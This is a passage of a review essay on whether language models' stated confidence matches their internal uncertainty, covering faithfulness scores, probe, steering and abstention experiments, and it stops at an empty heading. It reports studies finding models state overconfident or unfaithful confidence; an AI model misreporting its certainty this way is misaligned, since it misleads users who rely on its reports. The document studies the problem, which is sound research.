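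How consistently someone gives an answer is different from how sure they are of it, in the ordinary sense of "sure". Suppose a woman has to predict the colour of each ball drawn from a bag of 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, and each ball is put back after it is drawn. She should guess "red" every time, so her answers will be perfectly consistent, but she can honestly report being only 70% sure of each one.

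The tests in the 2024 paper avoid chance events by using factual questions with one right answer, but the difficulty can arise with these questions too. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that Portugal joined the European Communities in 1986 and a 40% chance that it was 1985 has good reason to answer 1986 every time. Developers who reward a model for right answers similarly encourage it to settle on its best guess. Its consistency would then show which answer it favours but not how strongly.

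Another difficulty is that lowering the sampling temperature to near zero would require a model to sound certain about nearly everything to count as faithful, even though the probabilities it computes would not change.

Another problem is that decisiveness is a reader's estimate of how likely the answer is to be true, but the score compares it with the chance that the model will not contradict itself. A model could get a perfect faithfulness score and still mislead readers who take its words in the ordinary sense.

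How consistently a model gives the same answer works better as an upper limit on its confidence than as a definition of it. A model that answers without reasoning and contradicts itself four times in ten has little basis for reporting certainty. But there may be grounds for doubt even when a model always gives the same answer, so reporting more confidence than its consistency supports is better evidence of an unfaithful report than reporting less.

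### What a cMFG score means

A simple average of the faithfulness scores would favour models that are usually consistent. If a model never hedges, its average faithfulness equals its average consistency, so a model with an average consistency of 95% would score 0.95. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten equal ranges of consistency, average the faithfulness scores in each range and then average the ten results. They call this measure *conditional mean faithful generation* (cMFG).

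They use 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose decisiveness has no relation to its consistency. A model that always sounds certain does score 0.5, but other patterns that ignore consistency score higher. If c is consistency, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and d is decisiveness, then

cMFG = 1 − average of |d − c|

which gives the following scores:

| How decisive the model sounds | cMFG |
|---|---:|
| Exactly as decisive as it is consistent | 1.00 |
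| Always half sure | 0.75 |
| A random level between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
| Always certain | 0.50 |
| The exact reverse of its consistency (d = 1 − c) | 0.50 |

The 2024 paper states that random decisiveness scores 0.5, but this is true only if the model chooses between complete certainty and complete doubt. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) gives 0 as the score for decisiveness that is the reverse of confidence, but no pattern can score below 0.25 under this formula.

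In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions. When asked simply to answer in one succinct sentence, the models never hedged and scored 0.52 to 0.57. This is weak evidence that their answers falsely conveyed certainty, because the prompt asked for brevity, and someone who writes "1961" on a quiz sheet isn't claiming to be certain.

Telling models to hedge if they were uncertain improved the results only slightly. The best score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on questions about mostly obscure people and works. Adding examples of good hedging lowered Gemini Ultra's score to 0.53 but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 0.58 to 0.63. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues give 0.5 to 0.7 as the typical range for leading models.

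A model that expressed 50% confidence in every answer would score 0.75, higher than any of these. A cMFG of 0.7 therefore does not show that a model hedges more when it is less consistent. Plotting decisiveness against consistency gives better evidence. Yona and colleagues did this for two of the best results and found a weak correlation in both. *MetaFaith* (2025), a follow-up study, reported a rank correlation alongside cMFG, which makes the relationship easier to check.

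### Agreement across 30 models

Correlations between stated and token-probability confidence are also low. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight tasks with fixed answer options. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared these ratings with the probability of the chosen option as a share of the total for all the options, which avoids the problem of one answer having several wordings. Across individual answers, the average correlation was 0.135.

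The two signals were more strongly correlated, at 0.48, when each was averaged for every combination of model, task and prompt. Much of this correlation arose because models with additional training to follow instructions tended to have higher values on both signals. Within that group the correlation was about zero, and among the other models it was 0.26.

A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean the reports are false, because models tend to use only a few ratings. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with evenly spaced token probabilities. If it rates the more probable half 10 and the rest 9, the correlation is 0.87. If it rates only the most probable answer 10 and the rest 9, the correlation falls to 0.17. The model never rates a less probable answer above a more probable one in either case.

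The correlation between a model's reports and its token probabilities is also lower when the token probabilities are bunched together. Suppose the reports differ from the token probabilities by random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the token probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is 0.89. If they have a standard deviation of 2 points, it is 0.20, although the errors are the same size.

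Zhang and colleagues found that smaller models without instruction training often gave ratings of 8 or 10, while larger models with it often had token probabilities near 1. Models and prompts that produced more varied ratings tended to have higher correlations, but their ratings also tended to be further from the token probabilities. More varied ratings can therefore rank answers better without being more accurate.

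The correlation also depended on the text around the question. Approving, critical and irrelevant remarks all raised the models' ratings and weakened the correlation between those ratings and token probability. Telling models to base their ratings on their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes recovering detail lost through bunching by using the probabilities of the digits in a rating to calculate a finer score, which takes into account the other ratings the model might have given. For example, if a model has a 50% chance of writing 90, a 30% chance of writing 95 and a 20% chance of writing 80, the average is 89.5, whereas a single reply would show only one of the three numbers. A large rise in correlation with this finer score would suggest that the written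 number left out information the model could express.

Other studies have found similarly weak agreement. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the average log probability of an answer's tokens explained only 4.9% of the variance in stated confidence. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) reports little or no correlation between stated and internal measures when two models translated text. The two kinds of measure performed about equally well, which suggests each carried information the other lacked.

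Bunching can hide differences between answers, but it is a less convincing explanation when the two signals differ greatly in average level. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above their average token-probability confidence for the same answers, a gap that bunching does not explain.

*Oops, Wait* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It found strong positive correlations between reasoning models' stated confidence and a score based on the probabilities of certain words in their reasoning. However, the score compared words associated with correct answers with words associated with incorrect ones, so it was designed to track correctness, unlike the plain probability of an answer.

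### Three measures of the same reasoning

The sceptical view predicts that different internal measures will give different verdicts on the same text. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this with seven models on mathematical, scientific, legal and other reasoning problems. They had another model rate how decisive each step of the reasoning sounded, then compared the ratings with three internal measures:

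- The activation-based measure combines token probabilities, using the model's activations to decide which parts of the previous step are relevant. It also carries over some of the confidence from earlier steps.
- The token-based measure is higher when the model strongly prefers one next token to the alternatives.
- The sampling measure restarts the model just before a step, draws ten continuations and counts how many are consistent with what it originally wrote.

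The table shows each measure's average for one model, QwQ-32B, on a set of very difficult expert questions. It also shows each measure's correlation with decisiveness across individual steps, averaged over models, tasks and prompts.

| Internal measure | QwQ-32B's average | Correlation with decisiveness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Activation-based | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Token-based | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Sampling | 0.70 | 0.16 |

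QwQ-32B answered 11% of these questions correctly. The average decisiveness of its language was 0.55, which was fairly close to the token-based measure but well below the activation-based one. For whole pieces of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the token-based measure but at only 0.10 with the sampling-based one.

The choice of measure also changed which model seemed more faithful. DeepSeek-R1-8B scored higher than QwQ-32B on the activation-based and token-based measures, but slightly lower on sampling. Gani and colleagues computed these scores with a version of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model shows, because some of the ten fixed ranges may contain few or no answers.

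Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single uncertainty signal that they put into words. The results fit that suggestion but do not establish it. The token-based measure has no natural upper limit, so the researchers divided it by 8 and capped it at 1, and a different divisor would have changed the faithfulness scores. The token-based and sampling measures could also be strongly related to each other, because their correlations with decisiveness, 0.63 and 0.10, allow a correlation between them of up to about 0.84.

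Their sampling measure also differs from the one in the 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues. Starting again from the middle of an argument tests whether the model would take the same next step, but not whether it would reach the same conclusion if it started afresh. The gap between 0.99 and 60% in the earlier example arose because the model did not always reach the same conclusion when it started afresh. If the model repeats the whole argument instead, two attempts can divide the problem into different steps, with no obvious way to compare them.

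### The same answer in a different context

Even one internal measure can give very different results for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) calculated the token probability of answers from five open models to four sets of questions. They changed only the text before each answer, keeping the answer and the model's stated confidence fixed.

The average token-probability confidence was 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The ranking of the answers by token probability changed too. The AUROC of the token probabilities rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change of context clearly reversed which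 of the two signals better separated right answers from wrong ones.

For a confidence report, 0.732 is a better match than 0.149 because it comes from the context in which the model wrote the answer. The lower figure probably reflects style as well as doubt, since a model given a bare question may be more likely to begin a full sentence than to write a short answer. Most of the difference in AUROC disappeared when the prompt simply asked for a short guess. None of the 20 combinations showed a clear reversal between that prompt and the original one.

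Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate. On trivia questions, the models gave the standard form of a correct answer 11 points more confidence than another accepted form. Across all the questions, they gave a right answer only 6 points more than a plausible wrong one. The models' own correct answers matched the standard form much more often than the alternative, so their ratings may partly reflect how they would have worded the answer.

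Some comparisons of stated confidence with token probability involve two different answers. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) used a separate prompt for each measure, and on multiple-choice questions in African languages, models chose the same option under both prompts only 73% of the time. If a model says it is 90% sure of B and gives C a token probability of 0.5, both figures can be accurate. Stated confidence was still worse calibrated than token probabilities on questions where the choices matched, so different answers did not explain the whole difference in calibration.

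### Hedging words on the model's own terms

A model's words could also match its consistency poorly because it uses those words differently from people. If it writes "perhaps" only when nine in ten repeated answers would agree, then "perhaps" means 90% for that model. Readers would misunderstand the word at first, but they could learn what the model means by it.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such a code in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the consistency of the sentences in which a model used it. They treated the absence of a hedge as another phrase.

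Within one set of questions, a phrase's average consistency predicted the consistency of new sentences with a mean error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different set, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. Even the lower errors are only modest evidence of a code, because errors are also low when most answers have similar consistency, whatever phrase they use.

The phrases also differed little from one another. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of the phrases' averages was usually less than 30% of the mean. Telling models that they had privileged access to their own uncertainty reduced these differences in all four models tested.

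Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to another, but this consistency often depended on the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan excluded sentences without hedges, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, still had a correlation of 0.78.

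These results weaken the defence that models use hedging phrases faithfully but with their own meanings. A hedge often indicates lower consistency than a plain statement, but in most models the choice between "probably" and "possibly" adds little reliable information. The test compares the phrases only with consistency, so it can't rule out that they follow some other internal quantity more closely.

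### Unfaithful reports or poor proxies

Low agreement could mean that models misreport their uncertainty or that researchers are comparing their reports with the wrong thing. To tell these apart, a study would first have to collect every signal for the same answer in the same context. It would also have to measure how repeatable each signal is, because random variation lowers correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of signal A × reliability of signal B)

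Reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same signal. Suppose token probability has a reliability of 1, because the model computes it the same way each time, and stated confidence has a reliability of 0.5. A perfect relationship between them would appear as a correlation of 0.71. For it to appear as 0.135, the reliability of stated confidence would have to be about 0.02. Random variation in the ratings alone is therefore unlikely to explain Zhang and colleagues' result, although bunching and the choice of internal measure could also contribute.

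The most informative comparison would be between the internal measures. If token probability, consistency and activation-based measures agreed closely in a given context, but stated confidence followed none of them even after correction for bunching, the problem would probably lie in the reports. If the internal measures disagreed, no report could match them all, and researchers would have to judge each report against the quantity that mattered for their purpose.

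Even a high correlation would not show that the stated confidence reports the internal quantity, because both could depend on a cue in the question, such as an obscure name. As with the injected thoughts, researchers would have to change the internal quantity and see whether the stated number changed too.

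## Whether the stated number comes from a state inside the model

Several research groups have altered a model's activations to see whether its stated confidence changes. Their results bear on two accounts of confidence from the study of human decisions. On a *first-order account*, a person's confidence comes from the same evidence that produced her answer, so a language model's stated confidence would restate the token probabilities behind its answer. On a *second-order account*, a person evaluates her answer using partly separate evidence, so a model would assess its finished answer using more than those probabilities.

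### Noticing an error after answering

The two accounts differ most clearly over whether someone can notice a mistake she has just made. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, worked out what each predicts. Take the woman listening for the doorbell with a d′ of 2, and suppose that rings and silences are equally common. On a scale where rings average +1 and silences −1, with a standard deviation of 1, evidence of strength x gives

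P(ring) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x))

If x is 0.5, she answers "that was the door" and is 73% sure. If x is negative, she answers that nobody rang. On the simplest first-order account, her confidence in her own answer therefore never falls below 50%, so she can never conclude that she is probably wrong.

Later evidence can change this. Suppose her dog, which usually barks at the bell, stays quiet, and its silence counts as −1.5 on the same scale. The total is now −1, and her confidence that the bell rang falls to 12%. Fleming and Daw call this a *postdecisional* model because confidence uses both the original evidence and any that arrives after the decision.

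In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, a person's answer and her confidence rating depend on two correlated samples of evidence with separate noise. Rating her own answer is much like rating someone else's. She considers her second sample, how reliable her answers usually are, and the answer itself, which is a clue to what the first sample showed, so she should be more than 50% sure even if the second sample favours neither option. In one simulation, her confidence in that case was about 70%. She catches the most errors when the second sample is accurate and only weakly correlated with the first. If the two samples are identical, the model reduces to the first-order one.

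As a stimulus gets stronger, people usually become more confident in their right answers and less confident in their wrong ones. All three models predict this, so the finding can't distinguish between them. Only the second-order model predicts that answering first itself changes confidence. According to that model, people who answer before rating their confidence will give ratings that better distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, and will be less confident overall, than people who rate first. Siedlecka and colleagues tested this by asking people whether a word solved an anagram they had studied. The ratings of people who answered first did distinguish right answers from wrong ones better. Those people were also less confident, but that difference could have been due to chance.

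The 50% limit applies only to questions with two options. On an open question, a model's most likely answer might have a probability of 0.3, so a model that only restated its token probability would still express doubt. A better test is whether a model's doubts about its answers follow token probability.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, ran such a test on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions, always choosing the most likely token, and rated its confidence. The researchers then showed it each answer again and asked whether the answer was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers and rejected 32% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, token probability did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), but stated confidence did (AUROC 0.74).

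Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this result rules out a first-order account. It is strong evidence against the simplest version, in which stated confidence restates the average token probability. But that average depends on wording, and a measure that grouped answers by meaning might have predicted the rejections better. The model also produces both the rating and the later yes or no by judging a finished answer, so the two could agree because they share the same mistakes.

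### Stored while answering or worked out on request

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, by an overlapping group at Google DeepMind, examines when a model forms its confidence. The model might combine the question and answer to compute confidence only when it has to write a rating. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as it is complete, store the result in its activations and retrieve it later. The timing is partly separate from the choice between first-order and second-order accounts, since a model could make a fresh evaluation on request or store a summary of its token probabilities.

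The order of the text in the prompt makes it possible to distinguish the two hypotheses. The researchers gave Gemma a question and the answer it had produced earlier, followed by a line break. The prompt then gave instructions listing ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with "Confidence:", after which Gemma wrote its rating. Gemma processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so at the line break it has the whole question and answer but not the request for a rating. If the rating depends on activations at the line break, the model computed something relevant before the request.

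The prompt began with a statement that the model would see a question and an answer it had given before. This could have encouraged the model to evaluate the answer, so the experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, which have no such statement.

**Steering.** The researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers that the model rated "Almost certain" and for 25 it rated "No chance", then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The same change had no effect at the next token. The effect at the line break is evidence that the model does not compute confidence only on request, since there would then be no confidence signal there to alter. All 50 answers were correct, so the groups did not simply differ in whether the answers were right. Still, an artificial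 change might affect the rating by a route the model does not normally use.

In a patching experiment, the researchers replaced the tokens of confident answers with uninformative averages, which reduced stated confidence to the lowest level. They then restored the original activation at a single position and layer. Restoring it at the line break recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none. The activation at the line break therefore contains enough information to restore part of the rating, even when the answer's tokens have been replaced.

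The ablation experiment left the answer intact and replaced the activation at the line break with an average from confident and unconfident trials. Some confidence ratings changed but many did not, so the model normally uses information from that position along with other sources.

To test whether the line break stores the answer rather than a judgement about it, the researchers moved its activation from one question to another. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a confident answer, and one from a high-confidence question raised the rating of a doubtful answer. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between questions with similar confidence. If the activation held only the answer to an unrelated question, it should not shift the rating this way. It could still do so if it held a general cue that low-confidence questions might share, such as obscure names.

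In the attention-blocking experiments, the researchers stopped one token from drawing on another. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token, so the model does not reassess the answer at the colon. With a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, and blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%.

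Gemma processes each token in 62 successive layers, and the effects at the line break came earlier than those at the colon:

| Experiment | Layers with the largest effect at the line break | Layers with the largest effect at the colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 21–25 | 30–35 |
| Patching | 25 | after 30 |
| Ablation | 25 | after 30 |
| Swapping | 26 | later than at the line break |
| Blocking (short prompt) | 22–28, drawing on the answer | 30–36, drawing on the line break |

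This order fits a route from the answer to the line break and then to the colon, though it is probably not the only route. With the longer prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. Stopping every later token from drawing on the answer changed 70% of ratings, and exempting only the line break reduced this to 40%. Some information therefore seems to pass directly from the answer to the tokens of the request, where the model could still be computing part of its confidence when asked for it. The researchers describe storage as the dominant mechanism, but not the only one.

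They also examined whether the stored signal is just a summary of token probabilities. Six such summaries, including the average and the lowest probability in the answer, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Inconsistent ratings account for little of this gap. Ratings of the same answers under two prompts correlated at 0.63, and correcting for that would raise the 10% only to about 16%. Steering, patching and ablation at the token just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, also had no effect on the rating. These results favour a second-order account, although the six summaries share the weakness of depending on wording.

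The same position matters when the model checks its answers. When Kumaran and colleagues made the answers unreadable, the model's d′ for telling its right answers from its wrong ones fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised it to 0.89.

The experiments covered few models. Most used Gemma without written reasoning. The researchers repeated experiments on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and on Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral. In Magistral, patching and swapping worked at the line break but ablation had no effect, possibly because the written reasoning contained the same information. The researchers did not test small changes in the wording of the request, or instructions to answer confidently or uncertainly.

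### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A signal inside a model could control its stated confidence and still be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for signals of accuracy and stated confidence in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. They had each model attempt each problem 50 times and trained a probe to predict how often the model would succeed. They trained another probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

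Each probe finds a direction in the model's activations along which the quantity it predicts increases. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains a good estimate of its accuracy but does not use that estimate when stating its confidence.

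A right angle alone is weak evidence for this, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Two quantities with perpendicular directions can also rise together, as height and weight do when plotted on the two axes of a graph.

Miao and Ungar's further checks are more convincing. When they removed ten directions that predicted accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. When they removed ten that predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. The highest correlation they could find between combinations of the two sets of directions was 0.40. The signals for accuracy and stated confidence are therefore largely separate but somewhat related.

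Miao and Ungar also report that the relation reverses when a model has to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply. They tested this with simpler directions, one from low to high confidence and one from low to high accuracy. The cosine between the two rose to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but it was negative in every layer and reached −0.63 when the model had to do both. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of a hard problem for a sign of competence.

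Their method does not support that explanation very well. In the combined prompt, they asked for the rating first and the solution second, and they recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal could come from the request to do both tasks, or from the different wording at the end of the two prompts.

Miao and Ungar asked models to rate their confidence using eleven versions of the request, some telling them to be extremely uncertain and others to trust their reasoning. They then compared activations for high and low ratings of the same problem to find a direction associated with stated confidence. Moving Llama 3.1 8B's activations along this direction raised its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 18% to 86%. Because the direction came from instructions about how confident to be, it may represent how confident the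 model has been told to sound rather than how likely it is to succeed.

### Circuits that raise confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts of a model that make it confident when it is wrong. They studied two 3-billion-parameter models, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. They measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured high ratings over low ones just before it wrote its rating.

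Researchers selected wrong answers that the model rated highly, but where substituting the correct answer sharply reduced its confidence. They then traced which of the model's connections produced the difference. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections accounted for most of it, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. The components that mattered were mainly in the middle and later layers, and at least eight of the top ten were usually the same across different sets of questions.

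Replacing the model's answer changes more than whether the answer is true, so Zhao and colleagues tried other replacements in Qwen2.5 3B. In one example, the model said that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect.

| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---:|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
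| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Replacing the model's answer with a wrong one reduced confidence about as much as replacing it with the right one. The circuit therefore responds to whether the answer is the one the model gave, and hardly at all to whether it is true. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) similarly distinguishes the truth of an answer from the model's commitment to it.

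This is evidence of poor sensitivity to truth, but a faithful report could produce the same result. If a model's internal state strongly favored "architect", a faithful rating of "politician" would be low. The result also depends on which cases were selected. For some other wrong answers, substituting the correct one raised the model's confidence, and none of the original ten components were among the ten most important. Ratings can apparently respond to the truth through other parts of the model.

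Zhao and colleagues argue more directly that the ratings are unfaithful. Earlier work suggested that a model's uncertainty arises largely in the parts that supply its facts, so a faithful rating should depend on those parts. But they found that the circuit for confidence shared only three of its ten most important components with the circuit for retrieving the answer. This counts against a simple first-order report, but we would expect some separation on a second-order account.

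Weakening the ten components reduced calibration error on questions about mostly obscure subjects from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. Both models had been far too confident, so lowering all their ratings would have reduced the error even if the new ratings separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

### Whether the findings conflict

A model's rating could come from a stored internal state that tracks correctness poorly, just as a fuel gauge can accurately show the position of a stuck float and still be wrong about how much fuel is left. The Google DeepMind experiments mainly provide evidence about where the rating comes from, while the other two studies mainly provide evidence about how well its source tracks accuracy or truth.

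The studies also examined different reports. Miao and Ungar's models rated their confidence before answering, so they could not have retrieved an evaluation stored after the answer. Zhao and colleagues chose cases in which the model was confidently wrong, whereas the DeepMind group compared high and low confidence more generally. In the DeepMind study, Gemma's stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71, so the state behind it was moderately informative. Gemma is also several times larger than the other models, and the separation between accuracy and stated confidence may differ at that size.

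The experiments at the line break support the causal part of Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection, but it remains uncertain what the stored state represents. For "90%" to also be an accurate description, the state would have to be something like an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. A general tendency towards high ratings could produce the same number.

### A forecasting model's probe and its stated probability

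A stated probability can also contain the right information on the wrong scale. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events, in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. The model read a question and some news articles, reasoned in writing, and gave a short answer with a probability that the answer would be correct. The researchers trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether each forecast would come true.

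| Confidence signal | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probe | 0.756 | 0.044 |
| Stated probability | 0.758 | 0.093 |

The two signals separated right forecasts from wrong ones almost equally well, but the stated probabilities were too high. Forecasts stated at about 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at about 75% came true 44% of the time. With these records, a reader could correct much of the overconfidence by treating "93%" as 70% and "75%" as 44%.

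The probe learned from the outcomes of past forecasts, while the stated probabilities had no such correction, so the probe's better calibration doesn't show that the model had a more accurate estimate and failed to state it. A test on mathematics problems supports this reading. Sarfati and colleagues used a version of Qwen3 8B trained to state calibrated confidence. After they adjusted its stated confidence using known results, the calibration error was 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143. The probe still separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, which was based on token probabilities.

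Two other GLM models provide better evidence of information missing from the stated probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the AUROC was 0.768 for the probe and 0.669 for the stated probability. For GLM-4.5-Air, it was 0.783 and 0.691. Some of the written reasoning already contained the final answer or a probability, which could have helped the probe. Excluding those cases, the probe's advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, though the latter could be due to chance. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that probes did better than stated confidence in three subject areas.

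Much of the forecasting model's signal was present before it reasoned. A probe at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. When the researchers made a 32-billion-parameter version answer immediately, its average confidence on each question correlated strongly with the confidence it stated after reasoning (rank correlation 0.90). Its confidence may therefore depend mainly on the question and the articles, and little on evaluating the finished forecast. In Gemma, by contrast, the important signal appeared after the answer. The tasks also differ. A forecaster's uncertainty comes largely from the event itself, so rereading the answer may add little.

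Sarfati and colleagues also changed the evidence by removing a real article or inserting a misleading one. Across 1,792 such changes, the probe's estimate and the stated probability moved in the same direction 84% of the time. But the articles could be affecting each one separately, without the stated probability depending on the signal that the probe reads.

### What a probe cannot show

A model may not use the information a probe extracts from its activations. In the error-checking experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, probes could predict the model's yes-or-no verdict from activations at tokens shortly after the line break. But when the model could not read the answer, restoring the original activations at those tokens did not help it notice its errors.

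A probe can also combine facts that the model never combines. Suppose a model's activations separately represent that a question names an obscure person and that it asks for a date. A probe trained on thousands of answers labeled right or wrong could learn that this combination usually leads to an error. The resulting estimate would come from the probe's training, so a different stated number would not show that the model had misreported an internal estimate.

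A probe's reading is not necessarily the model's true belief, or the right standard for judging its stated confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) compares a truth probe's reading, stated confidence and the probability of the answer before and after a user sends a follow-up message. After two kinds of message, the probe's reading rose in all 24 test sets for wrong answers that the model kept. After one of these kinds, the probability of the answer typically rose too, but stated confidence did not. A researcher who treated the probe's reading as the model's true belief would conclude that the model had become surer of its mistakes, even though its stated confidence had not risen.

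Changing the activations is a better test of what the model uses, but a negative result can also mislead. When Kumaran and colleagues ablated only the line break, Gemma detected errors as well as before. Ablating the last token of the answer at layer 27 left d′ at 0.82, and ablating both positions at that layer reduced it to 0.31. The line break did contribute to the judgement, but the researchers could see this only when they also disrupted the other source of the same information.

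## Whether stated confidence predicts what the model does

If a state inside a model produces its stated confidence, the same state may also affect whether the model answers. Researchers have mostly tested this through *abstention*, in which a model declines to answer or withdraws its answer. Whether a model abstains depends on how sure it is and how sure it has to be before it answers.

### An abstention experiment in four phases

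In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. In the first phase, the models had to choose an option. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option, then used another 1,000 questions to rescale these probabilities to match the models' accuracy more closely. In a separate prompt, they showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale.

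The second phase added a fifth option to decline. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though every question had one, and advised the model to play safe. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its token-probability confidence from the first phase helped predict which ones. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. Near that level, a ten-point increase in confidence made it about 12 percentage points less likely to decline. The effect of confidence was roughly ten times that of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily the researchers could find relevant text on Wikipedia.

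Under the rule for loss-averse bettors, a threshold of 77% suits someone who minds a wrong answer 3.3 times as much as she values a right one. But the prompt encouraged caution without specifying any penalties, so the figure describes GPT-4o's behaviour under that prompt rather than a fixed attitude to risk. Declining also raised accuracy only modestly, from 63.7% when GPT-4o had to answer everything to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. If it would have picked the same options in both phases, about 60% of the answers it withheld were right.

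In the third phase, the researchers steered Google's Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to declining and over 25 where the preference was weak, then steered along the difference between the two averages. Gemma declined 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered strongly towards high confidence. The researchers attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from declining to the answer options, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

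The steering clearly changed Gemma's behaviour, but that breakdown is less convincing. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it declined exactly when the fifth option was more probable than any of the other four. The researchers measured shifting confidence by the change in the gap between those same probabilities, which is almost a restatement of the decision. They also built the steering direction partly from the probability of declining, so it could represent a readiness to choose the fifth option as well as confidence in the answer.

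In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence affected its decisions about as much as the threshold did. But it was much more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of 46%. Gemma rarely declined under the original prompt, so the researchers had another model write 20 rewordings and used one under which Gemma declined every question at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's apparent responsiveness to the threshold therefore depends partly on the wording they selected.

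Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probability and question difficulty. The ratings correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4 with token-probability confidence and were worse than it at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the decision to abstain draws partly on a separate evaluation of the answer. The two signals could also be imperfect measures of a single quantity, in which case each would improve the prediction by correcting some of the other's errors.

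### Standing by an answer and being right

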